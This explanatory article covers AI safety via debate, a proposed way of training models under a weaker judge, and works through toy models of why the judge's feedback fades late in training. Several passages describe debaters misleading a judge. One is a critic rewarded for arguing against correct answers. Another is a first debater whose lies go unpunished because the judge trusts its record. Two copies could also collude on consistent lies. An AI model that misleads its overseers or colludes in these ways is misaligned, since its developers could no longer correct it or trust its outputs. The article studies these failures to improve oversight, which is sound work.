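# AI safety via debate: equilibria and the fading of the judge's feedback late in training

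## What is debate training, and where is it meant to end up?

Debate training is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their overseers cannot check. Two copies of a model argue over a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the argument and picks a winner, and the verdict becomes the model's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when language models were still too weak to test it on.

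Debate training addresses a problem with human supervision. Training on human judgement works when a person can either do the task or recognise a good result. For example, a person can see whether a robot landed a backflip without knowing how to control its joints. But an answer can contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but some of its objections will be mistaken, so someone has to point out those mistakes too, and so on. Irving and colleagues proposed letting two AI systems exchange these objections until they reach a point that the person can judge.

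In 2018 this worry was mainly about machines cleverer than their overseers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 Google DeepMind post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes a more ordinary version. A program can check whether a coding agent's work passes the tests, but not whether another programmer could maintain it. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), too many for people to read in time to give a reward. So developers use a language model as the judge, and convincing that judge is often easier than doing the task properly.

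### The rules of the game

The 2018 game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

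The judge also needs instructions in plain language. The paper's example is that the winner is the debater "who said the most useful true thing".

All the arguing is there for the sake of step 2. Once training is over, the game can stop as soon as the model has given its opening answer, and users need never see a debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton do the same in their version: they keep the first response and throw the rest away. (Other researchers hold debates between finished models to help a judge reach a decision. That is a different use of the idea, and it leaves the debaters as they were.)

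Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, one of the two debaters, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge could have felt sure of Bali before remembering about passports, and then sure of Alaska before hearing of the expedited service.

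Suppose that Alice, on hearing "Bali", had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii. Hawaii may well be better than either, but according to the paper Alice should still lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. This rule would be strange in an ordinary conversation, where people are supposed to learn from each other. Debate needs it because the complete case for any destination is a tree of points and counterpoints much too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single path through that tree. The path is good evidence about the tree only if strong opponents have each picked their best line and stuck to it, much as an amateur can learn something about the opening moves in Go from one game between experts. The rule also gives debaters a reason to improve their opening answer, which is the only part of the debate kept after training. If they could abandon a bad answer without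 penalty, they would have little reason to improve it.

The paper's one experiment with machine players used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. An honest player and a liar, who could both see the whole digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the players, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it didn't. With four pixels the gap was wider, with the honest player winning 85.2% of games in the first case and 59.7% in the second.

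### How a verdict changes the model

The judge's verdict reaches the model through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's behaviour and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a policy gradient method works out which of the model's parameters contributed to an output and whether to make that output more or less likely. According to Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation*, a high return raises the output's probability and a low return lowers it.

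The arithmetic is easy to follow in a toy case. The gradient bandit algorithm, which *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes and generalises, keeps one number for each option, its preference. A formula called softmax turns preferences into probabilities by making each option's probability proportional to *e* raised to its preference. Say the model knows only two answers to the vacation question, Alaska and Bali, each with a preference of 0, so that each comes up half the time. A win pays +1 and a loss −1. After a debate in which the model said Bali and won, the algorithm raises Bali's preference by

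step size × reward × (1 − probability of Bali)

and lowers Alaska's by step size × reward × probability of Alaska. With a step size of 0.4, Bali goes up by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2 and Alaska goes down by 0.2. The probability of Bali is now 1/(1 + *e*^−0.4), or about 60%.

The other copy of the model said Alaska and lost. Its reward of −1 moves both preferences by the same amounts and in the same directions as the first update, so the two updates together raise Bali to about 69%. If both rewards had been 0, neither update would have changed anything and Bali would have stayed at 50%. Practical systems usually subtract an average reward first, so an output becomes more likely only if it does better than average. The training signal is the part of the reward that differs between better and worse behaviour, so a reward that is the same whatever the model does provides no training signal.

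A language model has billions of parameters instead of two preferences. The judge also gives one verdict on the whole debate, so the opening answer and everything the debater says afterwards get the same reward.

In self-play, a model learns by playing against copies of itself. Irving and colleagues borrowed the method from Go, chess and the video game Dota 2, where it had produced very strong programs. Two copies with the same weights are equally able, which matters in a debate because a much stronger debater might get away with lies that its opponent could not refute. In self-play, the difficulty also rises as the debaters improve. A slightly better debater easily beats one that talks at random, and the opponent then has to improve to keep up. The judge normally stays fixed during training.

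### The equilibrium, and why it should be honest

In self-play, the model has no correct answer to copy. The hope is that training settles at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. If the judge in the vacation game can rank any two destinations, it is an equilibrium for both debaters to name the best one, because a debater who switches to a worse destination loses.

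However, the definition of an equilibrium does not involve truth. If the judge always sided with the longer speech, debaters would give long speeches at equilibrium. To argue that debaters would be honest at equilibrium, Irving and colleagues rely on one central claim, that lying is harder for a debater than refuting the lie is for an opponent.

They had informal evidence for it from a game between people. Two players see a photograph that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel of it. The honest player says that it shows a cat and that a small rectangle marks the cat's green eye. The liar has to maintain that it shows a dog, so he cannot admit to the eye and says that the green is a blade of grass. But grass would extend above or below the rectangle, so the liar now has to explain those pixels too. Eventually the players disagree about a single pixel that the liar cannot explain,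 and the honest player reveals it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from later the same year, restates the assumption as the claim that telling the truth is easier than lying. This is roughly the same idea, but it is looser than the game needs, because many lies are easy to tell. The game needs lies to be hard to defend in front of this judge against an opponent who knows better. The agenda also raises the questions of whether the assumption holds outside easily fact-checked statements, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are much more persuasive than they are. Irving and colleagues do not claim to settle either point, and they call the assumption an empirical matter for each setting.

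If it is true, they hope that in *all* Nash equilibria of the game both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and look for details or counterarguments that the other has missed. If only some equilibria were honest, training might settle at a dishonest one. They also hope that some version of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment in the toy case above, can find an approximate equilibrium and stay near it. However, they describe a possible cycle in which honest debaters forget how to catch lies and lying returns.

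The remaining hope is that debaters at equilibrium will be about as capable as a model trained with no safety measures. Developers would be slow to adopt a safe method that made their systems much weaker. "AI safety via debate" supports this hope with a theorem that perfect debaters could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far beyond what the judge could check alone. However, a model may have to use some of its capacity to learn to argue. The paper responds that arguing against one's own conclusions is a good way to think anyway, and that answers nobody can explain may not be worth having.

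It is hard to tell from the 2018 work how far these hopes hold. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Amodei and Irving acknowledge that debate might not reach optimal play or correct statements, and that they have no theoretical guarantees for self-play. No practical system will play optimally, so the important question is how debaters behave near the equilibrium. The paper describes its hope that they will be honest there as "far from a solid argument". The digit experiment cannot help answer this question because its players were not trained. They chose their pixels with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of the game before each move.

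### No one is forced to lie

In the 2018 game, both debaters choose what to argue for, and they may argue for the same thing. In a courtroom or school debate, by contrast, somebody has to take the other side. Irving and colleagues give two reasons for not assigning a debater to fool the judge. They would need to define fooling the judge in advance, and they have no such definition. Assigning that role would also deliberately train a model to deceive.

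The principle removes the obligation to lie, but only the judge and the opponent can remove the temptation. It also doesn't mean that two honest debaters are both rewarded. The authors consider rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but reject the idea because, without an independent test of honesty, the two copies could agree on a consistent pair of lies and both be rewarded. The debaters are therefore free to agree, but they still compete for the reward when they do.

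### Two answers, one answer, or assigned sides

The 2018 game is a two-answer debate, in which each debater gives its own answer and the judge compares them. Researchers have since used the name "debate" for quite different games.

In a proposer-critic debate there is just one answer on the table. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper that Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post summarises, trained one model in both roles on mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique, and a weaker model rules on whether Alice's final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25; in general Alice receives *r* and Bob 1 − *r*. (The rewards add up to one instead of zero, which makes no difference to the equilibria.)

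Bob therefore earns more the more often the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is right. One of the prompts told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode it. When Alice is right, the rewards push Bob towards misleading the judge, so the principle that no one is forced to lie no longer usefully covers both players. Brown-Cohen and Kenton openly accept this. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of guilt, and they care only about whether Alice's first turn is correct and aligned. Other designs give the critic more freedom. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic may agree or disagree with the proposer.

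With assigned sides, the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend. The digit experiment used this format, even though its authors believed that the best equilibrium has two honest debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used it to train debaters on reading questions with two possible answers, assigning each debater the wrong answer half the time. The format is still in use. A prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbids debaters to concede or to abandon their assigned statement. Assigned sides guarantee a disagreement for the judge to rule on, but they also require somebody to defend the wrong answer. And because the model never chooses its opening answer, rewards cannot improve that choice.

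### What the 2018 rules leave open

Both debaters can give the same answer only in the two-answer game, and if training goes as Irving and colleagues hope, they eventually will on a question with one best answer. Step 2 allows this, but step 4 still requires the judge to pick a winner, and the paper gives no rule for doing so when the answers match. A judge looking for the most useful true information might decide by the supporting statements. Another might call a draw, which scores zero for both debaters. Irving and colleagues note that behaviour near the equilibrium will depend heavily on the judge's instructions, particularly on how much the judge values a better argument compared with exposing a flaw, but they do not say how to apply either standard to two debaters who agree.

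## Why does the feedback fade when both debaters give the same answer?

The simplest ruling on two identical answers is a draw. A draw gives both debaters a reward of zero, which does not change the model's preferences. The model's choice of answer on any one question therefore improves only through debates in which its two copies disagree, and they disagree less often as the model settles on an answer.

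A toy model illustrates how quickly the feedback fades. Its numbers come from arithmetic rather than a training run.

### Two copies and two possible answers

Suppose a question has one good answer and one bad one. The debaters are copies of the same model and answer at the same time. Each gives the good answer with probability *p*. A debater gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. When the answers differ, the judge picks the better one with probability *q*.

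The answers differ if the first copy is right and the second wrong, or the other way round. Each case has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the debaters disagree in a fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) of debates.

When the judge decides a disagreement correctly, both debaters' updates under the gradient bandit rule from the vacation example raise the preference for the good answer. The winner's update raises it by the step size times (1 − *p*), and the loser's by the step size times *p*. Together they raise it by one step size, whatever *p* is. (In the vacation example, the two updates were 0.2 each and the step size was 0.4.) A wrong verdict lowers the preference by the same amount. A single disagreement therefore moves the preference as far late in training as at the start, and the feedback fades only because disagreements become rare.

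The judge is right with probability *q* and wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so an average disagreement is worth 2*q* − 1 steps in the right direction. Multiplying by the share of debates with a disagreement, and dividing by two to get the figure for one debater, gives the expected gradient on the model's preference for the good answer:

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)

With a judge who is right three times in four (*q* = 0.75), the numbers are these:

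| *p* | Answers differ | Both good | Both bad | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 81% | 1% | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 98% | 0.01% | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.01% | 98% | 0.005 |

The gradient shrinks by a factor of 25 as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The remaining gradient is also noisy. In 1,000 debates at *p* = 0.99, the copies disagree about 20 times, and the judge gets roughly 15 of those right and 5 wrong. A batch of 100 debates has about two disagreements on average, and about one batch in seven has none.

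The slowdown gets worse as training continues. If the step size stays small and fixed, moving the model from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about seven times as many debates as moving it from 0.5 to 0.9, and moving it from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about 68 times as many as that first move from 0.5 to 0.9. On its own, this is not much of a worry, because a model that is right 99 times in 100 has little left to learn about the question.

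The last row of the table is more troubling. At *p* = 0.01 the model almost always gives the bad answer, yet the gradient and the rate of disagreement are the same as at *p* = 0.99. A developer who looks at the rewards sees 98 draws in every 100 debates in either case. Raising *p* from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about eight times as many debates as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, and for most of that time the model is wrong in nearly every debate.

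The few disagreements distinguish the two cases if the judge is better than chance. At *p* = 0.99 the model's usual answer wins about three disagreements in four, and at *p* = 0.01 it loses about three in four. But it takes hundreds of debates on the same question to tell which case the model is in with any confidence, because nearly all the debates end in agreement, and those give no information about it. An answer key would show this immediately, but debate is for questions without one. Kenton and colleagues make a related point about deciding when to stop training. Developers cannot easily measure accuracy on the tasks where they most need methods like debate, so they cannot simply pick the best version of the model from the training run.

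In the toy model, *p* belongs to a single question, so a model's overall accuracy doesn't show how much it can learn from debate. A model that gets 75% of its training questions right might have *p* = 0.75 on every one of them, which is close to ideal for learning. Or it might have *p* = 1 on three quarters of them and *p* = 0 on the rest, in which case no debate would improve any of its answers. The value of *q* also need not stay at 0.75. If the mistakes that survive to late training are the subtle ones, the judge may do little better than chance on them. At *q* = 0.55, the gradient at *p* = 0.99 drops from 0.005 to 0.001. Below *q* = 0.5, it changes sign, and training pushes the model towards the bad answer.

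### How much of this is peculiar to debate?

Most of the slowdown would happen without any debate at all. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program compares the model's answer with an answer key and pays 1 or 0. A common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one against the group's average. If every answer in the group is right, or every answer is wrong, they all equal the average and the question produces no gradient. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of *G* answers is mixed:

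1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

For a group of two, this equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), the toy model's rate of disagreement. Larger groups are mixed more often but require more answers. At *p* = 0.99, a group of 16 is mixed about 15% of the time, compared with 2% for a pair, and uses eight times as many answers.

How fast the feedback fades depends on the algorithm. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show that GRPO's gradient contains the factor √(*p*(1 − *p*)) where the toy model has *p*(1 − *p*). The square root appears because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies differences when they are rare. Between *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99 the factor falls fivefold instead of 25-fold, but it still goes to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. They offer this as a simplified intuition, not a full theory of training, but their experiments suggest that losing the signal slows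 training. They trained a small second model to predict which questions would produce mixed results, and prioritized those questions. On a collection of more than three million mathematics problems, five models trained this way reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps.

The comparison is closer if a fallible judge replaces the answer key. Suppose the judge looks at one answer at a time, accepting a good one with probability *q* and a bad one with probability 1 − *q*. The reward is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The expected gradient is again *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1), as in the debate, so the draw rule doesn't explain the whole effect. Debate may even have a larger gradient, since the arguments are supposed to make the judge more accurate. If they raise *q* from 0.6 to 0.75, the gradient is two and a half times as large.

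Debate adds things that are harder to see in the gradient, one of which is that each debater's reward is relative to its opponent's. When a model plays against itself in a zero-sum game, its average reward is always zero, however good or bad its answers are. With an answer key, the average reward is *p*, so a developer sees 0.99 in one case and 0.01 in the other. Even the fallible judge with *q* = 0.75 would accept about 75% of answers in the first case and 26% in the second. A judge's score can mislead, but a score of 26% would at least prompt somebody to look at the question. In self-play, an error that both copies share doesn't change either copy's reward, so a developer can't detect it from the rewards.

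A model may often be able to see what is wrong with a bad answer even when it rarely produces the right one. But if both debaters have given the same bad answer, neither gains by pointing out the flaw, because the criticism would hurt its own answer as much as its opponent's.

The proposer-critic game of Kenton and colleagues doesn't have this gap, because Bob, the critic, gives no answer of his own and gets more reward for each vote he turns against Alice's answer. Alice's choice of answer still becomes harder to improve as *p* approaches 0 or 1, because that difficulty comes from reinforcement learning in general.

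When the debaters agree, they also get less practice. Demski's later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, considers this problem in a game where a debater may concede at any point. A debater earns 1 point for an apparently decisive refutation, loses 2 for suffering one, and gets nothing for conceding. If both debaters are honest, the second has no honest objection to make, so it concedes as soon as the rules allow. The later rounds, where the model would learn to defeat dishonest objections, then rarely take place. Demski doesn't expect this to slow training much, because the second debater has a reason to object if the first answer is poor. That is a fair reply when the second debater can see the problem, but it doesn't give the model practice against lies that neither debater is currently telling.

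When both debaters give the same answer, the judge could refuse to call a draw and pick a winner based on their supporting statements. This produces a reward, but the reward doesn't directly change the answer. If both copies of the model gave the same answer to the same prompt, the winner's update makes that answer more likely by exactly as much as the loser's makes it less likely, so the two cancel. The updates to the supporting statements don't cancel, because the statements differ. The model therefore learns to argue better for the answer it already gives, which may be useful if the answer is right but also makes the model better at defending wrong answers.

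### What the second debater earns by agreeing

So far, a draw has given both debaters the same reward. Other tie rules change whether the debaters agree at all. This is clearest when they answer in turn, and the second debater sees the first one's answer before deciding whether to agree or challenge it.

Suppose we now score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Let *t* be the second debater's score for agreeing. The first debater then gets 1 − *t*, so an ordinary draw is *t* = 0.5. Let *e* be the probability the second debater assigns to the first answer being wrong, and suppose the second debater has the right answer whenever the first is wrong.

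If it challenges, there are two ways to win. With probability *e* the first answer really is wrong, and the judge sides with the challenge with probability *q*. With probability 1 − *e* the first answer was right, so the challenger is defending a falsehood, and it wins only if the judge makes a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. The overall chance of winning is

*eq* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + *e*(2*q* − 1)

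A debater that wants to maximise its reward challenges when this is greater than *t*, which means when

*e* > (*t* − (1 − *q*)) / (2*q* − 1)

With an ordinary draw, *t* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for any judge who is better than chance, such as one who is right 90% of the time. The second debater therefore disagrees only if it thinks the first answer is more likely wrong than right. This is a sensible rule for an honest debater, but it hides a lot of doubt from the judge. A debater that sees a 40% chance of a serious error will agree and take its half point.

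Lowering *t* to 0.2 reduces the threshold to 0.125, so the debater with the 40% doubt will now challenge, and so will one with a 15% doubt. But when a debater with a 15% doubt challenges, it defends a wrong answer 85% of the time, as it expects to.

The threshold reaches zero at *t* = 0.1. At or below that value, the second debater always challenges, even with an answer it knows is a lie, because a lie still beats this judge one time in ten and agreeing gives no more reward than that. Suppose the first answer is right 99% of the time and the second debater can't tell when it is wrong. The judge will uphold about 11% of the second debater's challenges, and eleven out of every twelve that succeed will be lies. Training then reinforces these successes. A judge who knows the rule will also come to expect the second debater to lie.

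So a tie rule that makes honest agreement safe also makes agreement common, and debates that end in agreement do nothing to improve the answer. A rule that discourages agreement produces plenty of disagreement, but in much of it a debater is arguing for something false. A compromise between the two is difficult to aim for, because the threshold for challenging depends on the judge's accuracy as well as on *t*. With *t* = 0.2 and a judge who is right 95% of the time, the second debater challenges above a credence of about 0.17. With the same *t* and a judge who is right 75% of the time, it always challenges. The same judge may well be 95% accurate on one question and 75% accurate on another.

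Penalising agreement also adds little training signal on a question that the first debater nearly always gets right. If the second debater always challenges, and always has the right answer when the first is wrong, then the first debater wins with probability *q* when it is right and 1 − *q* when it is wrong. On the earlier scale of 1 and −1, the gradient on its answer is 2*p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1). This is twice the gradient when draws were allowed, but it still shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 1. At *p* = 0.99, with *q* = 0.75, the gradient rises only from about 0.005 to about 0.01.

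Raising *t* has the opposite effect. If agreeing is worth 0.9, the threshold with the 90% judge is 1, so the second debater never has a reason to challenge, even when it is certain that the first answer is wrong. Giving both debaters such a high reward for agreeing would be one form of the joint reward that Irving and colleagues rejected because it invites collusion.

If the debaters answer simultaneously, there is much less freedom in choosing the reward for a tie. Neither debater is second, so a rule that treats them alike must give both the same reward, which is 0.5 each if the rewards have to add up to one. Any other value would either favour one debater or make the game no longer zero-sum.

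### Early agreement and late agreement

Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to give the same answer and worry about behaviour near the equilibrium, but they don't connect the two. The connection came up in a 2020 online discussion, which the alignment researcher Abram Demski started by asking how a judge should decide debates.

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the participants, suggested that the judge choose whichever answer seems more likely to be true and flip a coin when the answers are the same. Kosoy argued that both debaters should then answer honestly at equilibrium. Demski objected that identical answers give no training signal, so training might stall before the model had found a good answer. He had understood ties to go to the first debater (*t* = 0 in the notation above), and he accepted that if the first debater gives the best answer, the second debater's best strategy is to find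 a plausible lie. Vojta Kovarik proposed letting the second debater repeat the first one's answer, with a draw as the default result, and thought that this would not give a very good training signal but might have better equilibria.

Both halves of Kovarik's remark hold in the toy model. If draws pay zero and the judge is better than chance, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to give the good answer. When *q* = 0.75, a debater that switches to the bad answer loses 0.5 on average. It is not an equilibrium for both to give the bad answer, because either debater could gain 0.5 by switching. If ties go to the first debater instead, the second debater gives the bad answer at equilibrium. The draw rule is better by this standard, but its drawback is the fading gradient in the table. The gradient also nearly vanishes when both debaters give the bad answer, so training can become very slow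 there even though it is not an equilibrium.

Demski also argued that this could easily happen early, because the two debaters are copies of one network and tend to give the same answer from the start, even before they have converged on a good one. The row with *p* = 0.01 in the toy model represents this case. Demski doubted that adding randomness would keep the copies different for long, because the noise gives the network no useful information and training may teach the network to ignore it. He gave three reasons why the gradient could point away from variety before the model has found a good answer: the right answer may be too rare, most random changes to the current answer may make it much worse, and the model may not yet be able to defend the right answer when it does come up.

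The second reason applies only when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose that the model gives a mediocre answer 90% of the time, a worse one 9.9% of the time, and the best one 0.1% of the time, and that the judge picks the better of any two different answers with probability 0.75. The mediocre answer is then paired with the worse one in about 18% of debates, while the best answer appears in only 0.2%. As a result, the expected push on the preference for the mediocre answer is about 0.044, compared with about 0.0005 for the best answer. The probabilities must add up to one, so as the mediocre answer gains, the best answer becomes rarer, even though it wins three quarters of its debates against other answers. If training follows the expected gradient in small steps, the best answer's probability falls more than tenfold before the worse answer becomes rare enough for the best one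 to recover.

This supports Demski's worry that variety can disappear too soon. It also shows that the worry isn't only about debate, since a policy gradient on a plain score for each answer can behave the same way. His claim that there is no training signal holds for a drawn debate, but as long as the model sometimes gives a different answer, the signal over many debates is small but not zero. It would be zero only if the copies never differed, for instance because each always produced its most likely answer.

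Kosoy replied to Demski that a draw is just a reward of 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a learning algorithm can keep exploring strategies that might earn more. But Kosoy conceded that a draw gives the debaters no incentive to look for flaws in each other's answers, so they may get less feedback from it.

In the toy model, a debater that found the good answer while its copy kept giving the bad one would do better than a draw on average. Whether the debater finds the good answer depends on how the training algorithm explores. A plain policy gradient method tries each answer only as often as the model already gives it, so the probability of the good answer, *p*, determines both how often the model tries it and how often the copies disagree. At *p* = 0.01, the first disagreement takes about 50 debates on average, which is practical. If the model gives the good answer one time in a million, it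 takes about 500,000.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove something close to this for a related method called Online DPO (Direct Preference Optimization). In each round, the current model produces two answers to the same prompt, a person or another model marks which is better, and the model is refitted to all the comparisons so far. Their example has only two possible answers, and the starting model seldom gives the better one. They show that, with constant probability, the model remains well short of the best achievable result for as many as ½*e*^(1/(8β)) rounds, where β sets how heavily the method penalises departures from the starting model. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

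Online DPO draws both answers from one model, as the two-answer game does, and the failure comes from that, although online DPO involves no arguing and uses a different update rule. Xie and colleagues add a term to the training objective that rewards exploration. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting method finds a near-optimal model efficiently even if the starting model rarely gives good answers. Kosoy's reply holds for an algorithm of that kind. With plain sampling, it also holds when the good answer is merely uncommon, but it offers little reassurance about hard questions on which the model's copies almost never produce the right answer, where Demski expected the copies to agree too early.

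## Why might an honest judge stop rewarding good arguments?

A draw doesn't change the model's answer, which is a reason to want the debaters to disagree. Disagreement only helps if the verdict depends on what the debaters say, and late in training the verdict may no longer depend on that. This can happen even when the judge weighs the evidence correctly and sincerely backs the answer that seems more likely to be true.

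The 2020 discussion began with this problem. Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, was willing to grant that problems with an argument are easier to point out than misleading arguments are to construct. He still doubted that debate made sense, because it wasn't clear what the judge should do. He wanted instructions for the judge that meet these requirements:

- They make truthfulness an equilibrium for the class of questions that debate is supposed to handle.
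- They give a good training signal away from equilibrium, so that training can plausibly get there.
- A person, perhaps with some coaching, would actually follow them, both while the debaters are still bad and once they have become good.

A judge who has watched a thousand debates has expectations about the next one, and may not be able to ignore them when asked to. Replacing the human judge with a model doesn't necessarily help. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human's verdicts, because human time is expensive, but such a model would learn the human's expectations too.

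The obvious instruction is to judge honestly, which means siding with whichever answer seems more likely to be true. Demski regards this as the ideal and would like debate to work with this instruction alone. His doubts start from school debating. If judges there voted for the side they believed, they would mostly vote for what they already believed and would seldom reward good arguments. An honest judge rewards only arguments that change the verdict, so a debater who improves but still loses gets no credit for improving. Catching an opponent in a lie doesn't settle the matter either, because while both debaters are still poor, one lie is only weak evidence about whose answer is right.

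### When the second debater is usually wrong

Suppose the debaters answer in turn, and the second loses if it gives the same answer as the first. Once the first debater has learned to give the best answer, the second can only look for a plausible lie. A judge who sees enough of these debates learns that the first debater is usually right, and an honest judge has to take that into account when choosing a winner.

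By Bayes' rule, the judge's odds after hearing evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. That strength is how many times more likely the evidence is if one answer is right than if the other is. If the first debater is right in 90% of debates, the odds start at 9 to 1 in its favour, so the second debater needs evidence stronger than 9 to 1 to win. If the first debater is right in 99% of debates, the second needs evidence stronger than 99 to 1.

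Suppose the second debater catches the first in a lie, and that this happens in 50% of the debates where the first answer is wrong and 5% of those where it is right. A caught lie is then 10 to 1 evidence that the first answer is wrong. If the judge's prior that the first debater is right was 0.9, the odds become 9 to 10, the chance drops to 47%, and the first debater narrowly loses. If the prior was 0.99, the odds become 99 to 10, the chance is still 91%, and the first debater wins even though the judge noticed the lie and weighed it correctly.

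A second, independent lie would be just enough to change that verdict. At 99.9%, it would take three lies. Each tenfold drop in the first debater's error rate lets it tell roughly one more lie without losing.

The problem may also get worse, because training won't discourage lies if they don't reduce the first debater's reward when its answer is right and occasionally make the answer more convincing. Suppose the second debater comes to catch the first lying in 25% of the debates where the first answer is right, instead of 5%. A caught lie is then only 2 to 1 evidence against that answer, which wouldn't change the verdict even if the judge's prior for it were 0.9.

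The arguments can also stop mattering altogether. If nothing the debaters can show in the time available would shift the judge's odds by more than a factor of 20, a judge who thinks the first debater is right more than about 95% of the time will always side with it. Each debater's reward is then the same whatever it does, so the training signal is zero, whereas in the two-answer toy model it shrank but never quite reached zero. The judge's accuracy would still look excellent, since always picking the first debater is right more than 95% of the time.

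Demski concludes that near-perfect honesty is not a stable equilibrium under this kind of judging, because past some point the signal gets worse as the debaters get more truthful. If the first debater slips a little, the judge may fail to notice and so may not start rewarding good arguments again. The judge has no answer key, and it learns the first debater's record largely from its own earlier verdicts, which already lean towards that debater.

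Irving and colleagues discuss a related worry called belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, finding people less prone to the bias, or instructing judges to rely on knowledge instead of belief. None of these would obviously help here, because belief bias is a reasoning mistake that Demski's judge isn't making, and a panel of such judges would share the same well-founded prior.

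The order effect depends on the judge knowing both which debater answered first and the first debater's record. Developers could try to hide the order. A model judge that stays fixed during training wouldn't learn the record as training went on, but it could already have learned the pattern from human verdicts, or work it out from a description of the rules.

### Adding a list of numbers

Demski tests the honest judge on an example where people can add only two numbers at a time and want an AI system to add a long list. Debate should be able to do this. Suppose the list is 3, 9, 4, 7, 2, 8, 6, 5, which adds up to 44, and a dishonest debater says 45. When asked to support this, it says that the first four numbers make 23 and the last four make 22. The honest debater disputes the 22, so the dishonest debater has to split that half too. It says that 2 and 8 make 10 and that 6 and 5 make 12,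 but the judge can add 6 and 5 and see that the second sum is wrong.

Each split halves the list, so a list of 1,024 numbers needs only nine splits. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. Alice says how many primes there are up to some large number and how many up to half of it. Bob says which half she got wrong, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single number. The judge then tests whether it is prime.

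The liar loses if the judge treats the exposed error as decisive. Demski objects that an honest judge would not treat it that way. After nine splits of the long list, the judge has checked one sum of two numbers, and the rest of the transcript is claims about sums it cannot check.

If the judge distrusts the debaters, these claims give it no evidence. Verifying one pair reveals very little about a total that depends on 1,022 other numbers. The judge can't tell who is right even if both debaters have mastered the method, so the debaters gain nothing by using it.

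A judge who trusts the debaters believes the first debater's total immediately. The judge then thinks the second debater's objections are probably lies, so it hardly matters whether the first debater answers them. Even a proven mistake at the bottom of the debate might be a slip that another slip cancels, leaving the total correct. A judge who is convinced that the first debater always tells the truth also has no settled way to interpret a lie, because that belief rules lies out.

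An honest judge would distrust claims early in training, when they are unreliable, and trust them late in training, when they are reliable. The judge wouldn't reward careful splitting in either case. Demski allows that a moderately trusting judge might work, but would want to see an argument for it. The arithmetic above offers some support, because a caught lie does change the verdict when the prior is 0.9. But an honest judge can't keep its prior at 0.9 while the debaters improve.

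### Making the first falsehood lose

One response is to have the judge punish lies directly instead of asking for its honest opinion on the question. Similarly, Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question.

In Demski's precise version of the idea, the first debater to state a falsehood loses, where a falsehood is anything the judge thinks is wrong, perhaps after hearing the opponent's arguments. If neither debater states one, the judge decides honestly. A debater caught lying loses however good their record is. Demski at first thought this rule would work because each debater would try to stay honest longer than the other.

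He then imagined a debate about a sum. The first debater says 92 and offers no support. The second says 91, and adds that the two halves of the sum come to 50 and 41. The first replies that this is a lie but doesn't say which part is false. The judge can't verify 50 or 41, so it can't identify a false statement by either debater. It therefore gives its honest opinion, which favours the first debater because that debater is usually right, and the first debater wins without explaining anything.

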